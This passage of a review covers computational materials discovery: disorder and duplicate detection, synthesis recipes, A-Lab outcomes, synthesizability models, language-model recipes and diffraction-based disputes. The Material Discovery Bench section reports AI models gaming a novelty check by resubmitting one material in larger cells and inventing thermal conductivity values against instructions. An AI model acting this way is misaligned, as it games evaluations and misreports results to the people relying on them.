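A generative model can avoid artificial ordering if it can put two elements on one site. The standard crystal file format allows this by listing both elements at the same position with the fraction of each. Jakob and colleagues point to Dis-CSP, a model by Petersen and colleagues that is trained on the ICSD and writes ordered or disordered crystal files as appropriate. It has much less training data than models like MatterGen, because databases outside the ICSD contain few disordered structures.

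Its output is also harder to check for stability, because researchers have to average DFT energies over many ordered arrangements. A cell with 16 mixed sites, half of them A and half B, has 12,870 arrangements before allowing for symmetry, and one with 32 has about 600 million. Peng and Zhong review the usual ways to avoid calculating them all. Some methods sample arrangements in proportion to how likely they are at a given temperature. Others use a single cell whose atoms have, on average, the same neighbours as in a random crystal. Learned potentials make the sampling much faster, but their errors matter because the energies of the arrangements may differ by only a few meV per atom.

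### How structure matchers miss duplicates

Even a perfectly ordered crystal can be described correctly in many ways. To compare two crystals, a matching program therefore typically reduces each one to its smallest repeating cell, looks for a way to line up the two cells, and then checks whether the atoms coincide within a tolerance.

Comparing every pair in a large database would take too long, so programs sort the crystals into groups first. *MC3D* (2025), a database of computed versions of known crystals, describes a typical procedure. The program groups crystals by formula, divides each group by symmetry, and runs the detailed comparison only within the subgroups. The strict symmetry step deliberately leaves some duplicates, which are expected to become obvious after relaxation. Grouping by formula matters more for a novelty check, because the program never compares a crystal with a version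 that has one element swapped or the same elements in a different ratio.

Tolerances can also make the number of unique structures depend on which crystal a program starts with. Suppose a program treats two crystals as the same if their cell edges differ by up to 20 percent, and three crystals have edges of 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30 units. The middle crystal matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. If the program starts with the middle crystal, it finds one unique structure. If it starts with either of the others, it finds two. *The importance of definitions in crystallography* (Anosova, Kurlin and Senechal, 2024) shows that every fixed tolerance has this flaw. If the program instead treats all crystals linked by a chain of matches as the same, enough small steps make every crystal the same as every other.

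Small movements of atoms can also greatly change the size of the smallest repeating cell. In a row of atoms one unit apart, the pattern repeats after one unit. If every second atom moves by a thousandth of a unit, the pattern repeats only after two units, so the smallest cell doubles even though nothing important has changed.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found a combination of these effects in Mn5Fe3O8, which MatterGen proposed. The cell has a square base 0.450 nanometres wide and is 0.884 nanometres tall, nearly the shape of two stacked cubes. If the height were exactly double the width, the calculated diffraction pattern would be identical to that of a disordered crystal with the table-salt structure. Juelsholt expects manganese and iron to mix because they are chemically very similar, though the ordered crystal remains possible.

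Some databases use fingerprints, short codes computed from each crystal, because comparing codes is much faster than comparing structures. But a fingerprint can merge different crystals. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026), which combines 14.6 million crystals, reports that one fingerprint would have merged 126,578 distinct zeolites (porous frameworks) into 281. The database's developers added a second key to keep them apart, and excluded crystals with partly occupied sites from fingerprint matching. *SWORD* (2026) introduces a fingerprint that covers disordered crystals. When its developers applied it to the ICSD, the largest group of duplicates had 155 entries among ordered crystals and 290 among disordered ones.

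### Measuring the distance to the nearest known crystal

A research group at the University of Liverpool replaced the yes-or-no match with a measured distance. Their method, described in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025), lists the distances from each atom in the cell to its 100 nearest neighbours, ignoring which elements they are. It then merges identical lists and records the fraction of atoms that each one covers. In table salt, every atom has the same list, which begins with six neighbours at 0.28 nanometres and twelve at 0.40. A two-atom cell and a 64-atom cell of salt therefore give the same result.

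Next, the method subtracts the distances expected from the crystal's density alone, so that faraway neighbours do not dominate the comparison. To compare two crystals, it pairs up their lists in the way that needs the least total change. A proposal's novelty is its distance from the nearest crystal in the database. If every atom in a crystal moves by a small amount, this distance changes by at most twice that amount, so a slight shift can't make a known crystal look very different.

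Widdowson and Kurlin compared 43 A-Lab products with the ICSD in about 18 seconds on a desktop computer. They also found 42 of the 43 in the Materials Project, as expected, since the lab had picked its targets there. More seriously, chemists had already made eight of the 43, one as early as 1964. For another product, MnAgO2, their method found a hypothetical ICSD entry from 2015 that a search by unit cell had missed because the two cells looked different.

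Comparing crystal structures while ignoring their elements helps to find swapped atoms but also matches unrelated compounds. The nearest ICSD entry to one A-Lab product, Mg3NiO4, was a lithium tantalum oxide, Li3TaO4, at a distance of 0.000 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). Both are disordered versions of the table-salt structure with cells of almost the same size. A distance of zero does not prove that a compound is known, so someone has to compare the compositions too. Widdowson and Kurlin did this by choosing the crystal with the most similar composition from the 100 nearest.

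Anosova and colleagues used an even simpler test for GNoME. They compared the numbers in the 384,398 published crystal files directly, without calculating distances between atoms.

| What the files have in common | Files with at least one match | Share of all files (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entire text | 2,311 | 0.6 |
| Every number, whatever the elements | 3,248 | 0.8 |
| Every number, rounded to four decimal places | 4,243 | 1.1 |
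| Every number, rounded to two decimal places | 18,228 | 4.7 |

Keeping one file from each group in the last row would remove 9,585 files, or 2.5 percent of the total. The real number of near-duplicates is probably higher, because this test misses crystals that are listed again in a different cell. Even so, duplicates seem to be a much smaller problem in GNoME than disorder.

The two problems also overlap. The largest group has ten files, nine of which combine Cd6Ru2 with different proportions of terbium, dysprosium, holmium and yttrium. These four metals are very similar and readily share sites, so if made in a furnace, the nine "compounds" would probably be nine compositions of one solid solution.

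### Whether a new mixture is a new material

If chemists have made Na0.5K0.5Cl, nobody would be impressed by Na0.51K0.49Cl, even if it had never appeared in a journal. Juelsholt points out that a solid solution has essentially endless possible compositions, most of them of no scientific or commercial interest. He thinks a new one matters if nobody has reported a solid solution of those elements or that structure before, if nobody has explored that range of compositions, or if the exact composition gives an unusually good property.

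Juelsholt applies this to TaCr2O6, the compound that MatterGen's developers reported making, in which tantalum and chromium turned out to share sites. Chemists had described the same structure with equal amounts of the two metals in the early 1970s, and that crystal was in the reference set for MatterGen's novelty check. He attributes the check's failure to match them partly to the arbitrary choice of cell, but the different ratio of the metals is enough to explain it if the program compares only crystals with the same formula. In his view, TaCr2O6 does not qualify as new on its properties either, since its measured bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals is close to the known compound's 181.

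A slightly altered compound can reasonably count as new, because small changes in composition can transform a material. The electronics industry, for example, depends on silicon with tiny amounts of other elements added. The ordering of atoms can matter just as much. Leeman and colleagues note that chemists treat diamond, zincblende and chalcopyrite as distinct structures, although zincblende is an ordered version of diamond and chalcopyrite is an ordered version of zincblende. They therefore don't propose a single rule, but ask anyone who announces a new material to explain how it differs from the known ones and, if the only difference is that its atoms are ordered, to prove that they are.

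This seems the right standard because it ties the claim to something an experiment can check. Within a well-mapped solid solution, chemists can usually estimate a new composition's cell size, and often its properties, from neighbouring compositions. A new composition is interesting mainly when it differs from these estimates.

Reported success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Di Gianluca and colleagues count a success only when the predicted ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. Three of their 34 attempts (9 percent) clearly meet that standard. The A-Lab's developers also count partly disordered versions of a target, and require only that the target be new to their prediction system. Under a similar rule, Di Gianluca and colleagues could have claimed 16 successes (47 percent) from the same samples.

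### The order in which to run the checks

Most of these checks take seconds per crystal, so it makes sense to run them before the slower calculations of energy and vibrations. A person's time is the scarcest resource, so people should review candidates only when the list is shortest.

1. Compare the proposals with one another and with the computed databases, using distances between atoms, and remove the duplicates.
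2. Search the ICSD in the same way, including its disordered entries, and compare the elements and their ratios in the nearest matches.
3. Estimate the chance of disorder from the formula. If it is high, put the similar elements on one shared site and search again for the simpler structure and for any solid solution that includes the proposed composition.
4. Recompute the energy and vibrations of the remaining crystals. Where two elements could plausibly share a site, also calculate how much energy the crystal gains by ordering and compare it with the entropy of mixing at the planned furnace temperature.
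5. Search the literature by hand before buying any starting materials, looking for the composition, for the same structure with related elements, and for studies of the whole family of compounds.

The hand search is necessary. Di Gianluca and colleagues relied mainly on the databases to exclude known compounds, and a more thorough search later found papers on three of the eight compounds that formed. One of them, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labelled it theoretical. A fourth, YCoSi3, appeared in a 1974 study that listed its composition but not its structure.

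## Choosing a recipe and trying to make the compound

A crystal that has passed all these checks still needs a recipe, which specifies the precursors, the furnace temperature, the heating time and the gas around the sample. The convex hull is little help with these choices because it compares a compound's energy with that of competing phases and leaves out the precursors and the order in which they react.

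### Why a stable compound may not form

Solids in a furnace react where their grains touch, so reactions usually involve two solids at a time, even in a mixture of three or four precursors. The first pair to react forms an intermediate compound, which reacts with another solid, and so on until the target forms or the reactions stop. Chemists call the energy that a step releases its driving force. For a given set of precursors, the total energy released on the way to the target is the same by any route. If an early intermediate is very stable, forming it releases most of that energy, and the last step has little driving force. That step may need a much higher temperature or a very long time.

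The A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, ran into this problem with the calcium iron phosphate CaFe2P2O9. Szymanski and colleagues report that one route first produced two stable phosphates, FePO4 and Ca3(PO4)2. With some iron oxide to balance the atoms, these can still form the target:

4 FePO4 + Ca3(PO4)2 + Fe2O3 → 3 CaFe2P2O9

However, the phosphates had a driving force of only 8 meV per atom left to form the target. Other precursors produced a different intermediate, CaFe3P3O13, which then reacted with calcium oxide:

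2 CaFe3P3O13 + CaO → 3 CaFe2P2O9

This step has a driving force of 77 meV per atom, almost ten times as much, and the yield of the target rose by about 70 percent. Both routes produce the same crystal with the same energy above the hull, so a stability calculation could not have predicted which route would yield more.

Precursors can also melt and cool into a glass, or evaporate before they react, which changes the ratio of elements in the mixture. Chemists therefore need a temperature high enough for atoms to move between grains but low enough that the precursors don't melt or evaporate. A common guide, Tammann's rule, sets the temperature at two-thirds of the lowest precursor melting point. Lithium carbonate melts at 720 °C and iron oxide, Fe2O3, at 1,565 °C, so the rule gives 480 °C for a mixture of the two.

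Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *The Precursor Genome*, used this rule to test how precursors react in pairs. They chose 46 common precursors and had the A-Lab heat all 1,035 possible pairs, with the temperature rounded down to the nearest 100 °C. They kept each pair at that temperature for only an hour, to catch early intermediates and distinguish slow reactions from fast ones. The dataset includes pairs that did not react and samples that became too liquid or clay-like for the robots to handle. An "unreacted" pair might still react at a higher temperature or over a longer time, but records like these are valuable because published papers mostly describe recipes that worked.

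### Comparing recipes by calculation

Schlesinger and colleagues use a formula that scores a recipe by how strongly it favours the target over unwanted products:

Γ = w0 × ΔG + w1 × C1 + w2 × C2

ΔG is the free energy change when the precursors form the target, which is negative if the reaction releases energy. C1 compares the target with the most favourable other product of the same precursors. C2 measures how strongly the target, once formed, tends to react with leftover precursor. The weights w0, w1 and w2 set the importance of each term. A lower Γ is better.

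LaNb3O9 and LaGaO3, the two lanthanum oxides from the first section, are almost equally far above the hull, but their recipes have very different scores. For LaNb3O9, C1 is 115 meV per atom and C2 is 186, because LaNbO4 forms so easily from the same precursors, and the resulting Γ is 102. For LaGaO3, C1 is 57 meV per atom, C2 is 55 and Γ is 40.

Schlesinger and colleagues calculated Γ for 2,495 published reactions that produced oxides of two metals. In 41 percent of them, the chemists had used the precursors that the formula ranks best, and in 92 percent Γ was below 100 meV per atom. This agreement is encouraging, but all these reactions had succeeded. Without failed reactions for comparison, nobody can tell whether a low Γ raises the chance of success or whether chemists tend to use a few common precursors that happen to score well. The formula also leaves out how fast atoms diffuse and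 how easily new crystals start to grow, and the current version covers only recipes with two solid precursors and no solid by-products.

### The A-Lab's 353 recipes

The A-Lab campaign is a larger test of recipes, and its results include the failures. Szymanski and colleagues started with Materials Project crystals with no experimental record that lay on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. They removed compounds that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements or already appeared in two collections of experimental data. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were calculated to be stable in air, and 57 of those had suitable precursors available.

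For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes identified similar known compounds and proposed up to five sets of precursors based on those used to make them. A second model chose the heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern.

If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm took over. It repeated the recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower to identify which intermediates formed, then raised the temperature in steps of 100 °C. It then looked for precursors that would avoid the unhelpful intermediates and leave a large driving force for the last step. It also recorded each pair of solids that reacted, 88 pairs in all. If a new recipe led to intermediates already recorded, the algorithm could skip the higher temperatures, which cut the number of experiments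 for some targets by up to 80 percent.

The 2023 paper reported 41 successes from 58 targets in a 17-day campaign. In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues corrected this to 36 of 57, or 63 percent, and judged four others inconclusive because known compounds could explain the same X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues dispute the identity of many of the products, but the campaign is still a useful record of how recipes fail.

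Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes produced their target. The lab tried an average of about six recipes per target, so one failed recipe is weak evidence that a compound cannot form. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 successful targets. The second algorithm raised the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced.

Szymanski and colleagues found no clear correlation between a target's computed stability and whether the lab made it. But all their targets were on the hull or very close to it, so stability could still matter for crystals 100 or 200 meV per atom above the hull, which they did not test. Di Gianluca and colleagues, who melted their elements together, found that the compounds that formed were further below the hull than most of those that did not. The difference may come from the method. Atoms mix easily in a liquid, so the final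 energies probably matter more there, whereas in a powder the reaction route can decide the outcome.

### The 17 failures

| Cause | Targets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | Y3Ga3In2O12, Mg3NiO4 |
| Evaporating precursor | 1 | CaCr2P2O9 |
| Glass instead of a crystal | 1 | Mo(PO3)5 |
| Error in the computed stability | 3 | La5Mn5O16, YbMoO4, BaGdCrFeO6 |
| Metastable target | 1 | Ta4PbO11 |

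All 11 slow reactions included a step with a driving force below 50 meV per atom. Chemists usually deal with such reactions by grinding the product again and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's algorithm could not choose any of these steps. When Szymanski and colleagues reground some of the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed, Y3Ga3In2O12 and Mg3NiO4. This is good evidence that those two reactions had failed only because they were slow. For the other nine, the evidence is mainly the calculated driving forces. More reactive precursors might also help, but the lab used only ones that are stable in air.

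The lab failed to make the chromium phosphate CaCr2P2O9 because the phosphate precursors, two ammonium phosphates, break down and evaporate above about 450 °C. The same precursors worked for manganese phosphates because manganese oxides react with them at a temperature low enough to keep the phosphate in a solid. The lab could learn this kind of rule from its records of which pairs of compounds react.

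Mo(PO3)5 melted and then cooled into a glass. In calculations, the glass can be as little as 61 meV per atom higher in energy than the crystal, which leaves only a modest driving force for crystallization.

Ta4PbO11 is metastable, and the lab obtained more stable competing compounds instead, as the calculations predicted. The section on recomputing energies describes the three computational errors, which include the LaMnO3 and Yb2O3 problems.

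The two extra targets raise the success rate to 38 of 57, or 67 percent. Szymanski and colleagues also report a rate of 70 percent (38 of 54), which excludes the three targets with computational errors. That rate is a reasonable measure of the lab's ability to find recipes. But those three targets should be included when judging computed proposals, because errors in the computed energy are one of the main reasons proposals fail.

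Failed attempts are also hard to learn from if the data about them is incomplete. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared the A-Lab's results with a measure of how closely a crystal resembles known structures. The comparison left out the 15 targets that the lab never obtained, because the public data lacks usable structure files for them. It therefore covered only successes and inconclusive cases, and could not test whether the measure predicts failure.

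### Models that predict synthesizability

Some researchers train models to estimate directly from a formula or crystal structure whether a compound can be made. Training requires examples of both compounds that chemists can make and compounds that they cannot, but there are almost no known examples of the latter, because a compound missing from the databases may still be possible to make.

The usual solution is positive-unlabeled learning, which treats known compounds as positive examples and all others as unlabeled. In a common version, many classifiers each learn to separate the known compounds from a different random sample of the unlabeled ones. Their combined predictions give every unlabeled compound a provisional label, and a final model is trained on those labels. The method assumes that compounds very different from known ones are less likely to be synthesizable.

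Developers typically report that their models recognize 80 to 90 percent of the known compounds held back for testing. This is an easy test, because a model that called every compound synthesizable would score 100 percent.

Schlesinger and colleagues therefore tested four models on 2,673 new oxides from a generative model, Chemeleon, and compared the predictions with thermodynamic calculations. They set two bounds based on known compounds: an energy above the hull of less than 100 meV per atom, and at least one recipe with a Γ of less than 100 meV per atom. Forty percent of the oxides met the first bound, and 16 percent met both. The table shows the share that each model classified as synthesizable.

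| Model | Input | All 2,673 oxides (%) | The 1,057 less than 100 meV per atom above the hull (%) | The 679 more than 200 meV per atom above the hull (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | Formula | 77 | 89 | 56 |
| SynCoTrain | Structure | 72 | 77 | 66 |
| PU-CGCNN | Structure | 50 | 58 | 39 |
| SynthNN | Formula | 14 | 23 | near 0 |

Three of the four models accept far too many compounds. SynCoTrain is nearly as likely to accept a crystal more than 200 meV per atom above the hull as one close to it, although oxides that unstable are rarely made. All four models agreed on only 14 percent of the oxides.

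The 14 percent of compounds that SynthNN accepted are largely different from the 16 percent that met both bounds. SynthNN accepted only about 40 percent of the oxides within both bounds, so those oxides made up fewer than half of the compounds it accepted. It also rejected three-quarters of the 136 oxides on the hull. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that SynthNN is stricter partly because its unlabeled examples were artificial formulas, whereas the other models trained on hypothetical compounds from databases, which are more like real ones.

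The test measures agreement with thermodynamics, not success in a laboratory. Some compounds within the bounds will be impossible to make, and chemists have made LaNb3O9 even though it is just outside them, with a Γ of 102 for its published recipe. The energies also came from a learned potential that tends to slightly overestimate the stability of generated crystals. But these problems are too small to explain why a model would accept most crystals more than 200 meV per atom above the hull. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that current models probably do no better than thermodynamic calculations.

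### Trying the highest-scoring candidates

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, tried to make compounds that their model recommended. Most of the team work at Altrove, a French materials company. Their model combines a score based on a compound's formula with one based on its structure. They applied it to 4.4 million computed crystals and kept about 15,000 that had very high scores and contained no platinum-group metals. Removing toxic compounds and everything except oxides left about 500. A language model with web search and a human expert then discarded compounds that seemed unrealistic or already known, which left 80.

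Prein and colleagues attempted 24 of these, chosen because they could share furnace runs. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles so firmly that the team could not analyse them. Of the other 16, seven contained the target, two had the same formula but a different or uncertain arrangement of atoms, and seven failed. The team reports a success rate of 44 percent, or seven out of 16. Counting the eight stuck samples as failures gives 29 percent, which is a better guide for someone planning a similar campaign.

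Most of the successes were not new. Nine compounds formed, either in the target structure or in another arrangement. Three of them were nearly identical to compounds that the Materials Project lists as already made. Three more had similar structures in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had wrongly marked them as theoretical. The model was trained on the same labels, so some of its "unsynthesizable" examples were probably real compounds.

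Prein and colleagues did not try to make low-scoring candidates, so they had no comparison group to show that the score helps. In an earlier trial, they attempted nine candidates from a model that used only formulas, and none formed. That is some evidence that including the structure helps, but the sample is small, and the candidates were mostly unrealistic variants of well-known compounds.

### Why success rates vary so much

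Other campaigns that report their failures have had success rates from zero to over 90 percent. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe several earlier campaigns along with their own 34 attempts.

| Campaign | Type of target | Attempted | Formed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | Three-element compounds with 18 outer electrons per formula | 16 | 15 | The predicted ordered structure, at an unreported composition |
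| Szymanski and colleagues | Mostly oxides and phosphates | 57 | 36 | The target, ordered or partly disordered |
| Prein and colleagues | Oxides with high synthesizability scores | 24 | 7 | The target structure, whether or not it was new |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Mostly metallic three-element compounds | 34 | 8 | An ordered crystal with the target's formula, whether or not it was new |
| Narayan and colleagues | Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | The predicted compound |

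The studies define success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable, but these differences can't explain the whole range. Gautier and colleagues had the highest rate even though they used one of the strictest definitions.

Their choice of targets probably explains much of it. They studied a single family of 483 compositions in which chemists already had a good sense of what is stable. For each set of elements, they calculated the energies of the known competing compounds and of hypothetical ones modelled on related systems, which made them less likely to miss an important competitor. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull formed by the competitors. That margin is about five times the median for the eight compounds that formed in Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiments, and roughly twice the typical error of a DFT stability calculation.

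Candidates from the large databases often have much smaller margins. Of the 31 targets that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. Two databases differed by about 100 meV per atom on both Ti2Pt8Ge and Ti2Pt8Si, and neither compound formed. Checking a second database is an easy way to find doubtful candidates before buying precursors.

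### Recipes from language models

General-purpose language models can also write recipes. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compared such recipes with a solid-state chemist's. The targets were layered oxides related to barium titanate, 12 of them known and nine unreported. The team carried out every recipe twice. If both recipes for a target failed, the chemist and the model each wrote a new one based on the results.

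| Targets | Chemist's recipes (%) | Language model's recipes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known, first round | 83 | 75 |
| Unreported, first round | 17 | 22 |
| Known, both rounds combined | 79 | 71 |
| Unreported, both rounds combined | 22 | 14 |

The language model did about as well as the chemist, and the differences are too small to show which was better. In the first round on unreported targets, the success rates of 17 and 22 percent came from three and four successes in 18 trials each. The standard for success was also lenient. A known compound counted as a success if any of it appeared in the sample, and an unreported target counted if the sample showed evidence of any new compound, intended or not. For most of the unreported targets, neither set of recipes produced a new compound.

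The failed attempts to make known compounds show that a recipe must provide the right conditions. LaNiO3 contains nickel in an unusually high oxidation state, so making it requires a strong supply of oxygen. The chemist's recipe, which used a molten salt, worked, but the language model's ordinary solid-state recipe did not. Both first recipes for La4Ni3O10 failed because the temperature and oxygen pressure were too low, but both revised recipes worked.

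The chemist's first recipe for Ba2CeO4 succeeded in one trial and failed in the other, although both followed the same instructions. Bassen and colleagues suggest that differences between furnaces, humidity or the quality of the starting powders could be responsible. A single attempt can therefore succeed or fail partly by chance.

Their most interesting new compound, Ba3PtO5, was made by accident. In a second-round recipe, barium carbonate reacted with the platinum crucible instead of the terbium oxide in it, forming a crystal with a structure type that nobody had reported. Bassen and colleagues credit the discovery to collaboration between people and the language model, but the recipe came from the chemist.

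Language models can also decide what to try next. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the A-Lab inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, for materials that react with air. Language-model agents chose compositions for a family of lithium chlorides that might serve as battery electrolytes, and the lab made and tested 352 samples. Only one of the agents' first 75 samples was both fairly pure and good at conducting lithium ions, compared with four of their last 75, but this improvement could easily be chance. The slowest step was heating, which took an average of 21 hours per cycle. With two furnaces that each hold six samples, the lab can make at most about 14 samples a day, however quickly the agents choose them.

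### Material Discovery Bench

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, released in August 2026, is a much harder test of language models. The company plans to sell materials-discovery tools and license new materials, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Seven language models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked computer chips. A candidate had to be dynamically stable, conduct heat at more than 20 watts per metre per kelvin and meet limits on its electrical and mechanical properties. Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

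The models found more than 500 materials that passed the calculations and that the company considers new. They also had to write a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria written by specialists in thin-film deposition, who also reviewed its grading and helped calibrate it. The table shows the grading results for the four models for which the company gives a breakdown.

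| Model | Materials found per run | Recipes a reviewer would not attempt | Recipes worth attempting but unlikely to succeed | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |

The grader judged only one of more than 500 recipes plausible, and the company was trying that recipe when it published the results. These verdicts are predictions, not experimental results, so some rejected recipes might work and the plausible one might fail. The company may also benefit from a benchmark on which general-purpose models do badly, since it plans to sell more specialized tools. Still, the grader alone is unlikely to explain such a high rejection rate.

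In contrast, Bassen and colleagues' language model did about as well as a chemist, but on very different tasks. Their targets belonged to a well-studied family of oxides that chemists make from common powders. In Material Discovery Bench, the models had to propose recipes for thin films of materials they had chosen for unusual properties. Recipes were most often rejected because they had no reasonable way to form the intended crystal structure. In many cases the problem may have been the material rather than the recipe, because there may be no practical way to make some of these crystals.

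Some models also exploited the scoring. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating cells. The novelty check compared the cells as submitted, so it counted each version as new. Claude Opus 5 did the same 10 times in one run. Reducing each crystal to its smallest repeating cell before comparing it, as standard structure matchers do, would have caught these duplicates.

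In another run, Claude Fable 5 submitted invented thermal conductivity values 15 times in a row. Its instructions were to submit measured values, which in a computer search means values from a simulation, and included a warning that the grader would recalculate them.

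## Identifying what was made

A furnace run leaves a powder, often a mixture, and chemists must then work out which compounds it contains. This step has caused the most public disputes about computer-proposed materials. Other chemists refitted diffraction data from the A-Lab's 2023 campaign and from MatterGen's one synthesized compound, TaCr2O6, and concluded that neither project had made a new material.

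### How chemists fit a diffraction pattern

Atoms in a crystal lie on many sets of parallel planes. X-rays reflected from neighbouring planes reinforce one another when they satisfy Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. A powder contains tiny crystals in every orientation, so a detector sweeping through the angles records a peak for each set of planes. By convention, chemists give a peak's position as 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns.

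Magnesium oxide, MgO, has the same structure as table salt, with a cubic cell 0.4214 nanometres wide. With the copper X-ray tube that most laboratories use (wavelength 0.1541 nanometres), the strongest peak in its X-ray diffraction pattern is at 42.9 degrees. Nickel oxide, NiO, has the same structure with a cell 1 percent narrower, and its strongest peak is at 43.3 degrees.

The positions of the peaks give the size and shape of the cell. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where in the cell. X-rays scatter from electrons, so heavy atoms scatter them more strongly than light ones, and the waves from different atoms add up or cancel depending on the atoms' positions.

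In Rietveld refinement, an analyst proposes a list of crystal structures and a program calculates the pattern their mixture would give. The program then adjusts the amount of each structure, its cell, its atom positions, the elements on each site and how far the atoms vibrate. It also adjusts the background and the shape of the peaks. It tries to minimize

χ² = Σ [(measured − calculated) / uncertainty]² / (N − P)

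where the sum runs over all N measured angles and P is the number of adjustable parameters. A χ² close to 1 means that the remaining differences are about the size of the noise.

The A-Lab automated this process. A neural network picked the likely compounds, and a second program decided which parameters to adjust. Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program by reinforcement learning on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li2MnO3, rewarding it for reducing the misfit in few steps. It gave reasonably accurate results on three test mixtures of Li2CO3 and MnO2. The training and tests were narrow compared with the campaign, which covered 33 elements and 40 structure types.

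Predicted crystals are also harder to identify because DFT with the PBE functional overestimates their cell volume by 4.3 percent on average. This shifts a peak near 43 degrees by about 0.6 degrees, which is more than the distance between the MgO and NiO peaks. A learned correction reduced the average volume error to 1.8 percent, which still leaves a shift of about 0.3 degrees. The A-Lab's refinement program could correct for the rest because it let the cell dimensions change by up to 10 percent. But the same freedom could also let the program adjust a model of MgO until its peaks lined up with those of NiO.

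### Why a good fit does not prove a structure

Rietveld refinement finds the best-fitting version of the structures the analyst proposed. It does not search for other structures that would fit equally well. There may be many of these, because a powder pattern reduces a three-dimensional arrangement of atoms to a single row of peaks.

One of the A-Lab's targets, for example, was Sn2Sb2Pb4O13. In the predicted crystal, tin and antimony occupy separate sites, but in a compound that chemists reported in 1986 they share sites at random. Tin normally has a charge of +4 and antimony +5 in these compounds, which leaves each with 46 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues calculated the X-ray diffraction patterns of both structures and found them almost identical. A measured pattern that fits the predicted crystal well will therefore fit the known one about equally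 well.

A wrong structure with little symmetry may fit the data well simply because the program can adjust many of its atom positions separately. If a more symmetrical structure fits about as well, chemists should prefer it.

The fit statistics can also hide serious errors. If a model leaves out a small peak and is therefore wrong by 10 times the uncertainty at five angles, this adds 5 × 10² = 500 to the sum. Peak shapes that are wrong by one uncertainty at 500 angles also add 500. The errors in peak shape hardly matter, but the missing peak may mean that the sample contains another compound or that the proposed structure is wrong. Chemists therefore look at the plotted fit as well as the statistics, and check whether the structure makes chemical sense.

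### Ruling out known compounds first

Because several structures can fit the same pattern, Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new compound has to show that known ones do not explain the data. Someone trying to make a compound of X, Y and Z should test the known compounds of any two of these elements, other known compounds of all three, the unreacted precursors and likely contaminants. There is reason to propose a new compound only if none of these explains the data.

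For example, the A-Lab's fit for Ba2ZrSnO6 left several strong peaks unexplained. In their reanalysis, Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known compounds. Two were leftover precursors, SnO2 and ZrO2. The other two were BaSnO3, at 44 percent of the sample by weight, and BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3, at 21 percent. BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3 has the same ratio of elements as the target, but its tin and zirconium share a site.

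### What Leeman and colleagues found in the A-Lab's data

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the A-Lab's results within days of their publication, VentureBeat reported. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton University on the full reanalysis by Leeman and colleagues. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that each made up at least half of their sample.

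| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the product | 18 | KMn3O6 |
| The structure file used in the fit differs from the predicted crystal | 8 | Mg3NiO4 |
| There is no evidence that the elements occupy separate sites, as predicted | 24 | MgTi2NiO6 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 | MgTi4(PO4)6 |

The counts add up to more than 36 because many compounds have several problems. The one exception was CaFe2P2O9.

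The evidence for the third problem, missing evidence of order, is much stronger for some compounds than for others. In Mg3MnNi3O8, the predicted ordering of magnesium and nickel would make the peak at 18.4 degrees 59 percent as tall as the strongest peak, compared with 33 percent in the known disordered compound. The measured peak was much lower than it would be in the ordered structure, which is good evidence against the predicted crystal. In MgTi2NiO6, ordering changes the peak heights so little that an ordinary powder scan may not show whether the sample is ordered. For MgV4Cu3O14, the peak that would indicate ordering should appear at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees and so could not show it.

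Leeman and colleagues accept that the lab probably made three of its targets, CaFe2P2O9, MnAgO2 and Y3In2Ga3O12. The last row of the table lists the same compounds, except with MgTi4(PO4)6 in place of CaFe2P2O9. By Leeman and colleagues' count, the lab succeeded with 3 of 58 targets, or 5 percent, and other groups had reported these three before the A-Lab paper appeared.

In 2023, mineralogists described one of the three, CaFe2P2O9, as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the mineralogists' report came out after the A-Lab paper was submitted. The prediction therefore seems to have been right, although the lab was not the first to publish.

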